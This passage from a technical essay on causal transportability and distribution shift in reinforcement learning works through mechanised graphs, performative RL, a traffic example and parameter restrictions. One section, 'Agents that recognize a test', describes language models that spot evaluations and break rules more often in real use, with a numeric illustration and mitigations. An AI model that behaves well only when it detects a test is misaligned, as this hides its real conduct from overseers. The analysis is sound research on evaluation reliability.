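Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. If somebody now moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the result depends on when the mouse learned its rule:

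| | Rule | Gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | Right | 0.70 |
| Cheese moves after learning | Right | 0.30 |
| Cheese moves before learning | Left | 0.70 |

Kenton and colleagues call a change post-policy if it comes after the agent has settled on its policy, and pre-policy if it comes before. Deploying a frozen network in a new environment is a post-policy change, and an ordinary selection diagram describes it well. If engineers retrain the network in the new environment, the change also reaches the action through the path $S \to M_R \to M_A \to A$. The action then needs a selection node too, and the engineers can't put the policy into the transport formula until training has produced it.

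In fine-tuning, engineers continue to train an existing network on new data. The same notation can show this, with a star for the new environment:

```
Training:       M_X → M_A      M_R → M_A
Fine-tuning:    M_A → M_A*     M_X* → M_A*     M_R* → M_A*
```

The fine-tuned policy depends on both environments and on how long fine-tuning lasts. A value calculated for the old policy no longer applies, and training may have overwritten rules that were still good, as in the pair of tasks where training on each undid what the agent had learned on the other. Some agents adapt without changing their weights. AdaRL's policy takes an estimate of the change as an input, so the new environment affects its actions through the agent's observations.

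The mechanised graph also gives the Sokoban criterion a second meaning, which is that a change is safe if a perfect learner who started again in the changed environment would arrive at the same rule. Kenton and colleagues determine whether a variable's mechanism matters for a decision rule with a test that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003. The test adds a new parent to the variable and checks whether the action and its inputs d-separate this parent from the later rewards. If they don't, the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule. Li and colleagues use the same test, with the selection node as the new parent. Kenton and colleagues assume that the learner chooses well in every situation, including those it never reaches, and this assumption failed in CoinRun.

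Causal theorists usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that a change in one gives no information about the others. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their arrows between mechanisms violate this assumption. The violation matters in the mouse example, where the two possible rules, always left and always right, have an average reward of 0.5 wherever the cheese is. Moving the cheese would therefore not change the expected reward of a rule picked at random. But training picks the rule that earns 0.70 in the original environment, and that rule earns less when the cheese moves. This loss comes from selection, as does the bias from maximizing over estimates, but it occurs even when every estimate is exact.

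Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with its design process. The same usually holds for a trained network and the process that trained it. In CoinRun, the training process responded to where engineers put the coin, but a finished network could run straight past the coin.

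*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this definition depends on how somebody draws the graph. In its example, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent if the graph includes mechanism nodes and none if it leaves them out, although the two models are essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure that doesn't need mechanism nodes. This is a good objection to the definition of an agent, but it doesn't affect the use of the graph here, because a frozen policy can't respond to a change it doesn't observe, whether or not we call the network an agent.

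### When the environment reacts to the policy

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines a selection diagram for one fixed pair of models, and selection nodes only send out arrows. (The similar nodes that mark how people get into a sample only receive arrows, as *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) points out.) The difference between the environments therefore has no cause inside the diagram. This assumption fails when the world reacts to the deployed policy. Researchers call such problems performative, and *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them with transition probabilities and a reward function that both depend on the policy.

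Suppose a navigation program sends a share $p$ of drivers over a bridge and the rest along a ring road. The bridge takes $10 + 20p$ minutes because it gets congested, and the ring road always takes 25. In the training data, almost nobody uses the bridge, so it takes about 10 minutes. A program that treats that time as fixed sends everybody over the bridge, which then takes 30 minutes.

Retraining on the new data doesn't help, since the program now sends everybody to the ring road, then everybody back to the bridge, and so on. Write $V(\pi; \pi')$ for the reward of policy $\pi$ in the environment that results from deploying $\pi'$. There are two different things the engineers could look for:

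$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stable: } \; & \pi_s \in \arg\max_\pi V(\pi; \pi_s) \\
\text{optimal: } \; & \pi_o \in \arg\max_\pi V(\pi; \pi)
\end{aligned}
$$

A stable policy is a best response to the conditions it creates, so retraining gives no reason to change it. An optimal policy earns the most once the environment has reacted. In the traffic example, they are far apart:

| Share sent over the bridge | Bridge | Average trip |
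|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 min | 25 min |
| 100% | 30 min | 30 min |
| 75% (stable) | 25 min | 25 min |
| 37.5% (optimal) | 17.5 min | 22.2 min |

The stable policy is no better than closing the bridge. Under the optimal policy, the bridge is 7.5 minutes faster than the ring road, so a retrained program would send more drivers over the bridge and the policy would not last.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods on these grounds, since they retrain repeatedly and stop at a stable policy. It aims for the optimal policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies stable mixtures of policies without assuming that the environment reacts only mildly. The traffic example needs such a mixture because neither sending everybody over the bridge nor sending nobody is stable.

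A better diagram often removes the problem. If the diagram includes traffic on the bridge as a variable, the rule $10 + 20p$ is an ordinary mechanism that stays the same under every policy. The engineers then don't need an arrow into a selection node, but they do need data from days with different amounts of traffic. The same approach works for recommendation systems that gradually change their users' tastes, because the policy affects tastes through the recommendations, and the state can include tastes. Changing the diagram is harder when somebody responds to the policy as a whole. If an opponent studies a program's strategy before choosing a counter-strategy, the diagram needs an arrow from $M_A$ to another mechanism, and the opponent may respond differently to each new policy.

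*Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning if their environment is too complex for any fixed policy they could store, and gives recommendation systems as an example. This is sensible when the environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or ageing hardware. But if the policy itself causes the change, continued learning can oscillate forever, as in the navigation program, or settle on the stable policy with its 25-minute trips.

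### Agents that recognize a test

The environment can also influence a frozen policy through its inputs. Suppose engineers test a language model before they release it, and its inputs contain clues to whether it is in a test:

```
S → O → A        Z → R ← A
```

The policy is the same in both environments, but the model may act differently because it sees different inputs. For example, a model might never break a certain rule when it recognizes a test but break it in 10 percent of all other runs. If it recognizes 95 percent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, it breaks the rule in 0.5 percent of test runs and 10 percent of real ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness (knowing that a run is a test) than GPT-6 Astra did.

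The action and its inputs still d-separate $S$ from the reward here, so the problem is coverage. Inputs without any sign of a test are normal in real use but rare in the tests. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.5 percent more precisely. Engineers can remove the signs of a test, although they may not know which ones the model uses. They can also check a random sample of real runs, which removes the mismatch between test and deployment, but only after the model is in use.

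### Who draws the diagram for pixels and text

Li and colleagues' Sokoban agents saw only pixels, but the diagram had nodes for the locations and the colour of the box. Li and colleagues could draw this diagram because they had designed the game. Nobody has a complete list of the variables behind hospital photographs or users' typed requests, let alone the arrows between them. A diagram with one node per pixel would be useless, because moving a coin changes many pixels at once and no single pixel represents the coin.

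Pearl and Bareinboim assume that scientists already know which mechanisms stay the same. Some researchers try to assume less. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets without a given graph, but an analyst still needs a list of measured variables from which to choose the set. AdaRL goes further by learning its state components from images, though its guarantee doesn't cover them.

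Phan and colleagues ask what values a mechanism's parameters can take, rather than whether the mechanism is the same. In their framework, each parameter of a structural causal model has a set of allowed values, and every environment takes one value from each set. A parameter that never changes has only one allowed value. They then calculate how these restrictions propagate through the graph to the quantity the program has to learn.

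Earlier learning can help more in a case with many selection nodes than in one with few. Phan and colleagues describe a chain of 100 linear steps from an input to an output, where each step turns one pair of numbers into another. A program observes only the input and output, so it has to learn four coefficients. Suppose only the first and last steps differ between environments. If the 98 steps in between lose no information, the changed steps can still produce any four coefficients, and nothing learned earlier helps. Suppose instead that the first step stays the same and the other 99 change. If the first step keeps only the sum of the two inputs, the output can depend only on that sum, whatever the later steps do. Once the program has learned this, it has two coefficients left to estimate instead of four.

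In another example from Phan and colleagues, a network has to assign one of two labels to coloured images of handwritten digits, and the relation of the label to digit and colour changes between environments. They assume that each image has hidden causes with 20 possible combinations of values, and that these causes produce images in the same way in every environment. They don't have to name the causes. From these assumptions, and some about the form of the distributions, they derive a two-layer network. In it, 47,040 coefficients describe how the causes produce pixels, and 60 other numbers describe how common the causes are and how they relate to the label.

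Engineers often freeze whole layers when they transfer a network. Here, the first layer contains the 47,040 coefficients, which stay the same across environments, and 20 numbers that reflect how common each combination is, which may change. Freezing only the coefficients gave the best results in the new environment, better than freezing the whole layer or training from scratch on up to 5,000 examples. Phan and colleagues note that training from scratch might catch up with more data.

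For reinforcement learning, they consider an environment with five states and four actions, where the transitions never change but the reward does. The reward is a weighted sum of two known features $\phi$, and each environment has its own weights $w$. The long-run value of an action under a policy $\pi$ is

$$Q_\pi(z, a) = w \cdot \phi(z, a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z, a)\, V_\pi(z')$$

where $V_\pi(z')$ is the long-run value of the next state. There are 20 values $Q_\pi(z,a)$, one for each state and action. But since $\phi$ and the transition probabilities stay the same, the two weights and the five state values determine all of them, which leaves seven numbers. A selection diagram would have a node on the reward and, without data from the new environment, no policy's value would be transportable. Phan and colleagues' analysis shows that the agent can still reuse most of what it has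 learned. It needs new data only to estimate the two weights, and can then calculate the best policy.

The warehouse with damaged parcels fits the same scheme. The selection node on the reward allows all four success rates to change in any way, but the restriction leaves only one unknown number, $d$. The engineers can estimate $d$ from a few trips at any speed on any floor, and they don't need it to choose the better speed.

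Somebody still has to know the restrictions or learn them from earlier environments, and they may not hold in the next environment, just as a marker may work differently in the next hospital. Phan and colleagues also assume that each parameter takes its value independently of the others. That is plausible for the strength of gravity and the smoothness of a floor, but not for the parameters of a retrained policy, because they depend on both gravity and the floor.
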